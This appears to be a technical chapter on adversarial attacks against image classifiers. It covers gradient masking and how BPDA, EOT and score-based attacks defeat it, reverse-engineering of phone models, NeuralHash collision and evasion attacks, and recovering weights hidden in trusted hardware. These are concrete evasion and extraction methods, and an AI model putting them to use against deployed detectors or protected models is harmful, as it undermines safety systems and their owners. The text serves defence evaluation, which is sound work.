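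An attacker who only wants a classifier that behaves like the target can get one far more easily. Jagielski and colleagues trained an imitation of a CIFAR-10 classifier using the target's outputs for 250 pictures and a method that also learns from unlabelled pictures. The imitation was 88.0% accurate and agreed with the target on 88.8% of test pictures. With 4,000 queries, its accuracy rose to 93.3%, compared with 95.8% for the target. The target was a WideResNet, and none of the extraction attacks above could recover the weights of that type of network.

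Training a copy on a classifier's outputs doesn't reproduce the classifier exactly. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a Fashion-MNIST classifier this way, with different random starting weights and a different order of training pictures. The copies agreed on 93.4% of test pictures, but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of random inputs. Even when the starting weights and the order were the same as the target's, agreement on adversarial examples rose only to 73.6%, because small variations in the processor's arithmetic changed the course of training. In contrast, when they extracted a network by recovering its weights, every adversarial example they made on the copy also fooled the original.

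## Does hiding or distorting the gradient stop the attack?

Many defences leave a classifier's adversarial examples in place and interfere with the gradient that an attacker would use to find them. This is called gradient masking, and rounding is enough to produce it. Suppose the defender of the three-feature classifier rounds each feature to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) still scores 0.6 and is labelled "cat". But rounding removes any tiny change to a feature, so every derivative of the score is zero, and the gradient no longer gives FGSM and PGD a direction in which to change the input.

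Rounding does not remove the adversarial examples. If the attacker lowers the first and third features by 0.16 and raises the second by 0.16, the classifier rounds (0.44, 0.46, 0.24) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), computes a score of −0.1 and returns "dog". Rounding reduces the budget the attacker needs from just over 0.171 to just over 0.15, so the defence has removed the gradient but made this input slightly easier to attack. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, explains that a robust model has its decision boundary further from the input, whereas masking leaves the boundary just as close and makes the gradient point somewhere else.

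### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, was an early case. During training, the defender divides the logits by a number called the temperature, T, before applying softmax. For the cat picture, a temperature of 30 would turn probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1% into 35%, 34% and 31%. The network has to learn much larger logits to make confident predictions. The defender trains one network this way, trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and sets T back to 1. The second network's logits stay large, so softmax gives the top class a probability of almost exactly 1.

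The cross-entropy gradient then shrinks towards zero, as it did when the example model's weights were 200 times larger. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) tested this on a network that told two handwritten digits apart. With T = 30, the logits were about 15 times larger than normal and FGSM mostly failed, but a targeted version, which lowers the loss of a chosen wrong class, succeeded.

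This happens because the cross-entropy's derivative with respect to the logit of the class it treats as correct is p − 1, where p is that class's probability. An untargeted attack uses the loss for the true class, whose p is almost 1, so the derivative is almost 0. A targeted attack uses the loss for a wrong class, whose p is almost 0, so the derivative is almost −1. In the enlarged example, the gradient of the loss for "dog" is (400, −200, 100), and a step against it leads straight to the boundary.

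Distillation can protect completely against untargeted attacks that rely on the cross-entropy of the true class, but not against all untargeted attacks, as Katzir and Elovici conclude. An attacker who wants any error can aim at each wrong class in turn, or use a loss on the logits as Carlini and Wagner did. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted attacks move in the same direction because their gradients differ only in length, and the defence works only by making the untargeted one too short for the computer to store. Katzir and Elovici also got the same accuracy and resistance from a single network trained at a high temperature, which suggests that the second network contributes nothing.

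Ordinary training can produce the same effect by accident. After training, the networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1, and their input gradients were then zero. The paper attributes these zero gradients to the limits of floating-point arithmetic and avoids them by using a modified loss on the logits.

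### Three ways to spoil a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner distinguish three ways a defence can spoil the gradient and describe an attack for each.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker replaces that step with a differentiable approximation only when computing the gradient. In the rounding example, the forward pass rounds the features as usual, and the backward pass treats rounding as returning its input unchanged. That gives the score a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5), and a sign step with ε = 0.16 produces the adversarial example above.

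The simple stand-in works whenever the step returns something close to its input. Other steps need a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding turns each intensity into a row of bits that record which thresholds it exceeds, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On the backward pass only, Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit with a number that stays at 0 below the threshold and rises steadily as the intensity increases beyond it. The resulting gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more iterations. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in on the forward pass too, some attacks worked far less well and others failed.

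A stochastic gradient changes from run to run because the defence uses random values. Suppose the example classifier keeps one randomly chosen feature on each run, multiplies it by three and ignores the other two. The gradient is then (6, 0, 0), (0, −3, 0) or (0, 0, 1.5), each of which misses two features. Their average is (2, −1, 0.5), the gradient of the original score. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over the defence's random choices at every step of the attack.

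Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a very long computation, such as a loop that gradually "cleans" the picture before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps together. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰ by the time it reaches the pixels. The attacker can avoid backpropagating through the loop by reparameterisation, which means writing the picture as h(z) and searching over z. Here h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged.

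### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues report that these attacks defeated six of those seven defences completely and one partially, each under the threat model its authors had chosen.

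| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Converting intensities to bits | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Non-differentiable steps, some of them random | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Classed as gradient shattering | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Dropping hidden units at random | EOT | 0% |
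| Random resizing and padding | Random choice of size and position | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long cleaning procedure | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | A long cleaning procedure | BPDA | 55% |

The percentages come from different datasets and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Unlike the others on the list, the detector was not proposed as a defence, and it missed adversarial examples made by an attacker who knew nothing about it. Defense-GAN partly withstood attack. It replaces each picture with a similar one from a generative model. Reparameterisation found adversarial examples that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have left unchanged, but the real version altered them enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

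Several of the original evaluations left out an obvious stronger attack. The paper that introduced random resizing and padding dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible. The strongest attack it tested left 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten.

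Masking can also reduce the robustness a model would otherwise have. A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% at ε = 8. BPDA cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% of a network with adversarial training alone. The encoding weakened the attack used to generate adversarial examples for training, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

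The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen more defences. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper about a similar failure in systems that retrieve documents for language models, reports that the outcome of their examination was the same.

### Attacks that don't need the gradient

An attacker can also ignore a hidden or distorted gradient and work from the scores. Uesato and colleagues did this with SPSA, which compares scores at points a small but finite distance apart, so it works even when a defence includes a step with no derivative. They used it to estimate the obscurity of several defences, which is the gap between the highest possible loss and the loss an attack reaches. Nobody can compute the highest possible loss for a large network, but if a better attack reaches a higher loss,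 the gap is at least the difference between the two attacks' losses.

An ImageNet classifier defended with JPEG compression was 15% accurate on adversarial pictures made against the undefended version, with ε = 2. Applying SPSA to the compression and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% to about 10% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. Uesato and colleagues think a longer search might have lowered it further, because the cleaning procedure meant that every query required a lot of computation.

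The high-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans pictures before classification, failed even though it did not mask the gradient. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know about it. Its developers also ran what they called a white-box test, but they made the adversarial pictures on the classifier without the denoiser. In a replication of that test, accuracy was 75%. Because the denoiser is differentiable, ordinary PGD could attack the denoiser and classifier together, which brought accuracy to 0%.

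An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of pictures. This is what one would expect if the gradient were giving good directions, though it doesn't prove that the remaining pictures are safe. Uesato and colleagues add that defenders need good gradients too, because adversarial training must find adversarial examples quickly and gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude slower.

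An attacker with a sealed copy that returns logits can use SPSA, or can train a substitute network and use its gradients without needing any from the defended model. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, take the pictures they want to alter, add random noise at several levels and record the defended model's logits. They then train the substitute to reproduce those logits by minimising the squared difference. The substitute learns from the noisy versions how the defended model's logits vary around each picture. Because the substitute is differentiable, they can attack it with Carlini and Wagner's loss and test the resulting pictures on the defended model.

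Hashemi and colleagues used this method against thermometer encoding and a defence that blanks out random features, without knowing that either was in place. Two detectors also failed, but the attacker had to know that a detector existed and see its output. The attacker learns how the classifier behaves near chosen pictures, which is far easier than recovering its weights.

### A front end that spoils the gradient without breaking it

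The ICLR defences contained an obvious cause of masking, such as a rounding step or a random choice. Boytsov and colleagues produced severe masking in models that had neither. They put a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, the backbone. This front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds its input directly to its output and normally helps gradients to flow. They froze the backbone and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the training data, with a learning rate of around a millionth. This produced severe masking every time, across three datasets and several kinds of classifier.

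The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with ε = 8. The last two columns are for ensembles that choose one of three models at random for every query.

| Attack | Backbone | Backbone with front end | Random ensemble of backbones | Random ensemble with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 0% | 88% | 2% | 89% |
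| PGD with gradients estimated from scores | 3% | 5% | 66% | 64% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 76% | 74% |
| PGD that bypasses the front end | Not applicable | 0% | Not applicable | 3% |

Adding the front end eliminated nearly all of standard PGD's success, although the model remained almost completely breakable. AutoAttack's gradient attacks did somewhat better but still left the model with 75% accuracy. Against this single model, an attacker with only the scores would have done much better than one who relied on the gradients.

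The random ensemble hampers score-based attacks such as Square Attack, which keeps a change if the score improves. Each query may go to a different model, so a better score may only mean that the query went to a weaker model. Randomness alone doesn't stop gradient attacks, because the three backbones share an architecture and the same changes fool all of them. The front ends stop those attacks, so the combination resists both kinds.

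The attack in the last row relies on the front end barely changing the picture. It computes the gradient of the backbone alone and uses it to attack the whole model. This is a form of BPDA in which the replaced component is already differentiable.

Boytsov and colleagues got their most extreme result with backbones adversarially trained at ε = 2. On CIFAR-10, the random ensemble was 94.4% accurate on unaltered pictures and 90.8% accurate at ε = 8 against AutoAttack's gradient attacks (with EOT) followed by Square Attack. The best score at the time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, was 71.1%, so the ensemble would have led by almost 20 points if the leaderboard accepted randomised models. When they made adversarial examples on the backbones and tested the ensemble on those, its accuracy fell to 18.2%.

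AutoAttack can work against a randomized defense when the gradients are not distorted. On a random ensemble of three different architectures without front ends, each adversarially trained at ε = 8, accuracy was 64% under ordinary PGD and 47% under AutoAttack. The latter was slightly below the average for the three models attacked separately. Gradient masking by the front ends, rather than randomness, therefore seems to have defeated AutoAttack when they were present. The paper does not explain how the front end distorts the gradient, although checks for numerical errors found none.

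Access to gradients is therefore less useful to someone attacking a copy than knowledge of the model. With a sealed copy that returned only scores and input gradients, an attacker could run all of AutoAttack, but not the attack on the backbone alone, which took accuracy from 90.8% to 18.2%. An attacker with a readable copy can run that attack immediately.

Standard gradient attacks failed in the experiments at the lower level of access, but other attacks might still work. An attacker with a sealed copy could average the results of many more queries to overcome the random choice, or train a substitute model as Hashemi and colleagues did. If the defender built the model on a published backbone, the attacker could download that backbone and wouldn't need the copy's weights.

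### Would blocking input gradients stop a network from learning?

Katzir and Elovici argue from their analysis of distillation that no defence can block targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn. Training needs a strong gradient whenever the network gives the wrong answer. A targeted attack treats the attacker's chosen class as the right answer, so the loss function produces the same strong gradient as it would for a mistake in training.

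The argument is correct about the gradient at the logits, but training only needs that gradient to reach the weights, while an attack needs it to reach the pixels. A defender can block the gradient from reaching the pixels without affecting how it reaches the weights, as rounding does. In the example, the derivative of the score with respect to the first weight is the rounded first feature, 0.6, which doesn't depend on the derivative of the rounding step. The network can therefore learn normally from pictures whose input gradient is zero.

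Boytsov and colleagues' results also count against the claim. They trained their front ends by gradient descent, and the resulting models resisted targeted gradient attacks. On the single model with a backbone trained at ε = 2, an untargeted version of PGD reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 92.6%. Adding AutoAttack's two targeted gradient attacks lowered it only to 92.4%.

Blocking gradients would conflict with learning only during training. Distillation changes the temperature after training, and Katzir and Elovici end by suggesting that researchers train a network first and then impede its ability to learn. A defender can therefore block the input gradient, but the adversarial examples remain, and an attacker can still find them using a stand-in, the scores or another model.

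### Recognising masked gradients

An evaluator who sees an attack fail needs to know whether the model is robust or the gradient is misleading. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than an attack with them, as Square Attack did against the single model with a front end.
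- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some pictures. It should always succeed, since it could turn every picture plain grey.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Gomes treats masking as a matter of degree and adds another sign of it, a large gap between the effects of one-step attacks and stronger ones. His clearest case is a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 16. It was 71% accurate on unaltered pictures and 88.5% accurate on pictures altered by FGSM, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. In networks like this, the loss rises steeply close to the picture and then drops again, so a single long step overshoots the peak. This loss shape was an unintended result of training the network to resist FGSM.

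Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not catch every case, but other researchers began to use it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The defence is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or hidden values and learns how much to add. Its developers reported that it shows none of the five signs.

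Popovic and colleagues tested it on adversarially trained networks with 100 ImageNet classes and ε = 4. Under 10 steps of PGD, the network without noise was 50.9% accurate and a version with noise was 60.6% accurate. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, which is 6.4 points below the network without noise. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist but concede that it would still miss some cases.

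Recent papers still infer too much from finding no signs of masking. *DRIFT* (2025) proposes a randomised defence and reports that the defence's gradients are neither tiny nor huge and match slopes measured from small changes to the input. This is good evidence against rounding errors and shattered gradients. But Gomes's network would probably pass the same check, because its gradient gives the correct slope at the picture and is misleading only further away. *Fluently Lying* (2026) studies an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in pulses, and argues that the detector does not mask its gradients because white-box attacks affect it more than transferred ones. That rules out one of the five signs, but the paper leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

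### Newer defences and re-evaluations

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". It makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them using CrossMax, which adjusts the scores so that no layer or class dominates and then takes the third-highest score for each class. The defence seemed promising partly because its gradients looked meaningful. When an attack changed a blank picture to make the network classify it as "cat", recognisable cat features appeared, an effect researchers had previously seen in robust models.

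Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested whether the original evaluation could have detected a weakness. They rebuilt the classifier's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one only 60% of the time. A plot of the loss also showed many spikes, which largely disappeared when they averaged over the defence's randomness.

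Their attack on CIFAR-10 used only known techniques. AutoAttack had reduced accuracy to 61.8%, and PGD with 500 steps reduced it to 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that version and tried the resulting pictures on the real defence, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. EOT lowered this to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a logit loss lowered it to 11.3%. Using the better of this attack and a second adaptive attack for each picture left 10.9%. The same method left 13.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used 100 test pictures for each dataset, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall in accuracy is far larger than that.

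An early version of the re-evaluation had a serious error of its own. Its code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach ten times the budget, which exaggerated the attack's strength. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected the figures. They now recommend saving the final adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program.

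Some recent defences have held up better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classifying it. One model, Hyperprior, showed typical masking, and its robust accuracy collapsed under adaptive attacks. Two models that produce more realistic reconstructions lost only a little robust accuracy. For one of these, PGD with the true gradients was the best attack or close to it, as expected when gradients aren't masked. At ε = 16, however, a BPDA attack with a learned stand-in sometimes did better, which suggests that the model's gradients become less useful at larger budgets. These results are encouraging, but they come from the paper that studies the defence, and earlier defences also looked sound until other researchers attacked them.

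Mistakes in evaluation software can also hide a weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes work by Kassis and colleagues on diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a generative model. Existing pipelines computed the gradient through this process incorrectly, and a tool called DiffBreak now computes it correctly. The review also cites evidence that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings and so appear more robust than it is. It finds no single test procedure that covers deterministic defences, randomised defences and newer kinds of system.

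The same problem occurs in privacy research. Model inversion attacks reconstruct training data from a trained model, and some defences work by changing the gradients these attacks follow. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that researchers had tested these defences with fixed attacks and settings, so some of the apparent privacy came from weak tests.

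Other defences are designed to distort the gradient that an attacker estimates from scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes one that consistently pushes this estimate in a wrong direction, because averaging many estimates removes random noise but not a consistent error. In the paper's tests, the defence resisted EOT and PendulumAttack better than two earlier defences did. PendulumAttack repeatedly estimates a defence's pattern and exploits it. These are only two adaptive attacks, both chosen by the defence's designers, and by the paper's own account, its measurements don't establish why the defence works.

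The protection also works only if the attacker sees nothing but the scores and keeps trusting them. If the distortion was added to an ordinary classifier, an attacker with a readable copy can remove it and compute the true gradient. An attacker with a sealed copy can ignore the scores and search using the labels, which must stay mostly correct for the classifier to be useful.

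## Does locking the copy in a compiled file or secure hardware stop the attack?

Distorting the gradient doesn't stop an attacker with a readable copy, so a developer who ships a classifier inside an app or a camera may try to keep the weights unreadable. The weakest protection is a compiled file that runs the model but can't compute gradients. Some developers also scramble the file. A stronger protection is to put some or all of the layers in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor.

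### Compiled models in phone apps

TensorFlow Lite (TFLite) is the most popular software for running neural networks on phones. A developer trains a model in an ordinary framework, then converts it to a TFLite file so that it runs efficiently. TFLite has no functions for computing gradients or reading intermediate results, so an attacker can't apply PGD to the file directly.

A compiled file still contains the model's weights. Early attacks on app models made little use of them. Researchers looked online for a similar model, fine-tuned it, and relied on adversarial examples transferring from it to the app's model. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could instead convert the app's own file back into a model with gradients. They collected 173,905 Android apps, found TFLite code in 674 of them and extracted 244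 models. Existing conversion tools restored gradients for 16 of these models, while their own tool, REOM, did so for 226.

Most of the obstacles were optimisations for phones rather than security measures. A TFLite file often stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 255, with a scale and a zero point for converting it back. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 128, the weights of the three-feature classifier, (2, −1, 0.5), become 228, 78 and 153. Standard frameworks don't compute gradients for numbers stored this way, but subtracting 128 and multiplying by 0.02 recovers the original weights, so the gradient can be computed again. REOM makes this kind of conversion throughout the model. It failed on 18 models that used custom or outdated operations it couldn't find equivalents for.

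The converted models behaved much like the originals, differing in accuracy by at most 1.36 percentage points across nine classifiers. Zhou and colleagues ran PGD on the converted models and tested the resulting images on the originals. For comparison, they ran the same attack on a fine-tuned lookalike of each model. The table gives the success rates for five of the nine classifiers under two ℓ₂ budgets.

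| Classifier | Lookalike, budget 0.01 | REOM, budget 0.01 | Lookalike, budget 1.0 | REOM, budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 4.56% | 89.03% | 10.23% | 99.65% |
| Plants | 2.64% | 72.31% | 41.40% | 99.92% |
| Birds | 1.30% | 56.00% | 27.72% | 99.49% |
| Fruit | 0% | 2.90% | 4.02% | 99.55% |
| Sign language | 0% | 0.60% | 12.42% | 100% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in attack success from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. This result compares the lookalike at a budget of 1.0 with REOM at 0.01, and it covers only the ImageNet classifier, where attacks at 0.01 succeeded more often than on any other classifier. On four of the nine classifiers, at most 3% of attacks succeeded at 0.01. At 1.0, attacks through REOM succeeded at least 96% of the time on all nine.

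The smaller budget may also be too small to use in practice. If intensities run from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ change of 0.01 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture moves each feature by less than 0.00003. An ordinary image file stores intensities in steps of about 0.004, so saving the picture would erase the change.

The comparison also leaves out an attacker who runs the app's own file while searching for adversarial examples. The lookalike attack never does this, although anyone who has the file can do it as often as they like. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues ran two attacks that need no gradients, one of them the Boundary Attack, with a much larger ℓ₂ budget of 15. These fooled the original TFLite files about as often as the converted versions. The jump from 10.23% to 99.65% therefore shows how much better the attack works with the real weights than with a lookalike's, but not how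 much the missing gradient protected against someone who queried the file.

### Scrambling the file

A team with some of the same members had proposed a countermeasure nine months before REOM. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that rewrites both the model file and the software library that runs it. The tool gives every layer a random name and moves the weights out of the model file into the library's compiled code. It also adds false layer sizes, false connections and dummy layers, which confuse someone reading the file but don't affect the model's output.

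In tests on ten models, scrambling left the outputs unchanged and raised running time by about 1% and memory use by about 20%. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but the libraries grew, so total size grew by 3 to 60 MB. Zhou and colleagues report that the scrambled models resisted the best tools then available for reading and attacking app models.

A phone still has to use the real weights whenever it runs the model, and its owner controls the phone. *DynaMO* (2024) reports that attackers can extract information from models scrambled by existing methods if they observe the program while it runs. It proposes a scheme that links the scrambled operations together and makes the process more random. In tests, the new scheme resisted both the tools that read model files and the attack on the running program, but the same researchers designed the scheme and the attack and ran the tests.

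Even perfect scrambling would only hide the copy's internals from the attacker. The scrambled model would still give the same output as the original for each picture, so an attack that uses only scores or labels would work just as well.

### NeuralHash

In 2021, Apple announced a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse on users' devices before the images reached its iCloud storage service. The system used NeuralHash, a neural network that converts a picture into a 96-bit code, or hash. Similar pictures should get similar hashes, and the system would look for matches in a database of hashes of known abuse images. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

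NeuralHash works much like 96 two-class classifiers that share a network, though it outputs a hash instead of a label. The network reduces the picture to 128 numbers, and each bit of the hash records which side of a boundary those numbers fall on. An attacker can therefore use the input gradient to flip a bit, just as they would to change a classifier's label.

The perceptual hashing network had to be on users' devices to do its job. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted its weights from a Mac and rebuilt it in a framework that computes gradients. They compared their version with a separately extracted copy on 100,000 pictures, and the hashes differed in a single bit. Other people had already published the weights, so an attacker with no skill in reverse engineering could get a readable copy.

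Struppek and colleagues first tried to force collisions, which means altering a harmless picture until its hash matches one in the database. Someone could use such pictures to flood the system with false alarms or to incriminate an innocent person. The attack succeeded for 90.81% of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. This was easier than matching an arbitrary hash, because each attack aimed at the closest of about 20,000 hashes in a stand-in database made from pictures of dogs. The attack also had no fixed limit on how much it could change a picture. The largest change to any intensity in a picture averaged about 16% of the full range, and some pictures had visible patches of colour.

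Their second attack only had to change the hash, so that a picture in the database would no longer match. It changed at least one bit of every picture's hash, in about five steps on average, and the largest change to an intensity averaged about 0.2% of the range. A system that accepts near matches would still catch a picture whose hash differs by one bit, but with larger alterations the attack could flip more than half the bits of every hash.

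Struppek and colleagues think blocking access to the gradient would make these attacks hardly feasible, but they doubt a company can do this for a network that runs on users' own devices. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, tested what an attacker could do with only the hashes. They found the hash changes almost linearly as one picture blends into another, which makes it predictable without the weights. Their evasion attack changed the hash in all 10,000 tests, usually with little visible effect on the picture.

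No attempt produced an exact collision. The best pictures matched the target hash about six standard deviations better than chance, or roughly 77 of the 96 bits if the bits of unrelated hashes behave like coin flips. Hiding the weights therefore seems to have made collisions harder but evasion no harder. The collision result is weak evidence, though, because each attempt used only about 1,100 hashes and could only combine 250 existing pictures. Someone with a sealed copy could search for far longer.

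### Hiding the first layers

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a model better than a scrambled file does, but it has little memory. TrustZone, the TEE in many Arm processors, offers no more than 30 MB in some configurations, while a large image classifier can take more than 500 MB.

Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023) proposed hiding only the layers nearest the input. They designed this defense, Pelta, for federated learning, where a dishonest participant could search their copy of the shared model for adversarial examples and use them against the other participants.

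The two-unit network from the discussion of weight recovery shows the idea. Its score is 2 max(A₁·x, 0) − max(A₂·x, 0), with A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0.6, 0.8). At the input (2, −1) both units are active. Backpropagation first computes the derivative of the score with respect to each unit's output, which gives (2, −1). It then multiplies by the incoming weights to get the input gradient:

2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −0.8)

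Pelta puts the weights A₁ and A₂ in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The attacker can still compute (2, −1) but can't combine it with the hidden weights to get the true gradient. If they guess that the weights are (0, 1) and (1, 0), they get a gradient of (−1, 2). Moving in that direction lowers the score, whereas following the true gradient would raise it.

The layers hidden in the trusted execution environment (TEE) have to be the first ones. During training, a participant's device computes gradients for the layers and keeps them in memory. If the TEE hid only a middle layer, the attacker could directly read the gradients of the layers before it.

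Pelta assumes an attacker who follows the rules of federated learning but examines everything in their device's ordinary memory. They can run the model, but they know nothing about the hidden weights and have limited time before a new version replaces the model. Pelta also assumes that nobody can break into the TEE, and it excludes side channels, which are indirect leaks through, for example, timing or patterns of memory use.

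In a longer paper, Queyrut and colleagues tested the design on several types of classifier. ViT-L/16 and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. BiT-M-R101x3 and ResNet-56 are convolutional networks. The next table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that the model had classified correctly, with ε = 8. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The memory figures are estimates for the ImageNet versions of the models.

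| Model | Share in the TEE | TEE memory | PGD, unshielded | PGD, shielded | APGD, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.34% | 15.16 MB | 1.2% | 99.2% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.61% | 11.97 MB | 0% | 96.2% | 88.9% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0045% | 0.07 MB | 0% | 74.1% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-56 | Not reported | Not reported | 0% | 81.3% | 57.1% |

Without the shield, APGD reduced all four models to 0%. Hiding just over 1% of ViT-L/16 therefore seems to have made it almost perfectly robust.

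Queyrut and colleagues also tested a pair of models, ViT-L/16 and BiT-M-R101x3, choosing one at random to classify each picture. Under an attack designed to fool both models, the pair's accuracy was 27.2% with neither model shielded and 98.8% with both shielded. With only ViT-L/16 shielded, accuracy was 49.7%, because the attack then concentrated on BiT-M-R101x3 and reduced that model's accuracy to 0.3%.

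### How strong was the attack on Pelta?

The attacker in these experiments could compute the gradient only as far back as the first visible layer. To change the picture, the attack enlarged that gradient to the picture's size, using random numbers in place of the hidden weights. For a vision transformer, this gives an almost arbitrary direction. In the tests of the pair, PGD did hardly any better than random noise within the same budget, leaving ViT-L/16 with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for noise.

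The convolutional networks resisted the attack less well because their intermediate gradients keep the layout of the picture. Even a random enlargement of those gradients can put the changes in roughly the right places. APGD also uses the loss to guide its search and can return to the best point so far, which may explain why it did better than PGD with the same poor directions. Queyrut and colleagues conclude from the weaker protection that the TEE should hold more layers.

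A serious attacker would try to replace the hidden layers with something better than random numbers, most obviously the backward-pass stand-in used against the ICLR defences. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that training a good stand-in gets harder as the hidden part grows, until it takes as much computing power as training the shared model. That argument is reasonable for a large hidden part, but the hidden part here is at most 3.61% of the model.

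The attacker may already have a good approximation of the first layers. Developers often fine-tune a published model, and *TEESlice* (2024), which studies the theft of models and private data when a model is partly inside a TEE, points out that attackers can use such public models to improve their attacks. This applies to Pelta too, because the published first layers would be a good substitute if fine-tuning barely changed them. Queyrut and colleagues leave this attack to future work and suggest that defenders could avoid it by training their own first layers.

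For vision transformers, the attacker may even be able to calculate the hidden weights. The hidden part multiplies each patch x by a matrix E and adds a fixed vector e that depends on the patch's position:

z = xE + e

Pelta is supposed to keep the results of the hidden steps inside the TEE. But Queyrut and colleagues also explain, when they discuss running costs, that the last hidden layer's output has to leave the TEE so that the visible layers can continue. Suppose the attacker can read this output for two pictures. Subtracting one from the other removes e and leaves

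z′ − z = (x′ − x)E

The attacker chose both pictures, so E is the only unknown. In ViT-L/16, each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 features, so each column of E has 768 entries. A 224 × 224 picture has 196 patches, all multiplied by the same E, so the difference between two pictures gives 196 equations for each column. Five pictures give four independent differences and 784 equations per column, which is normally enough to solve for E. The attacker could then complete the chain rule exactly.

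Queyrut and colleagues hid two learned quantities, E and e, so that an attacker couldn't recover both without ambiguity. The attack doesn't need both, because the input gradient doesn't depend on e. Queyrut and colleagues didn't test this attack, which would fail if the device could somehow keep z from the attacker. DarkneTZ, an earlier design, also splits a model between a TEE and ordinary memory. *TBNet* (2024) similarly argues that an attacker who watches the data going into and out of DarkneTZ's protected layers can train substitutes for them.

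Attacks that use only scores don't need any of this. In the two-unit example, an attacker can use one-sided differences to recover the complete input gradient, (1.4, −0.8), in three queries, even though A₁ and A₂ never leave the TEE.

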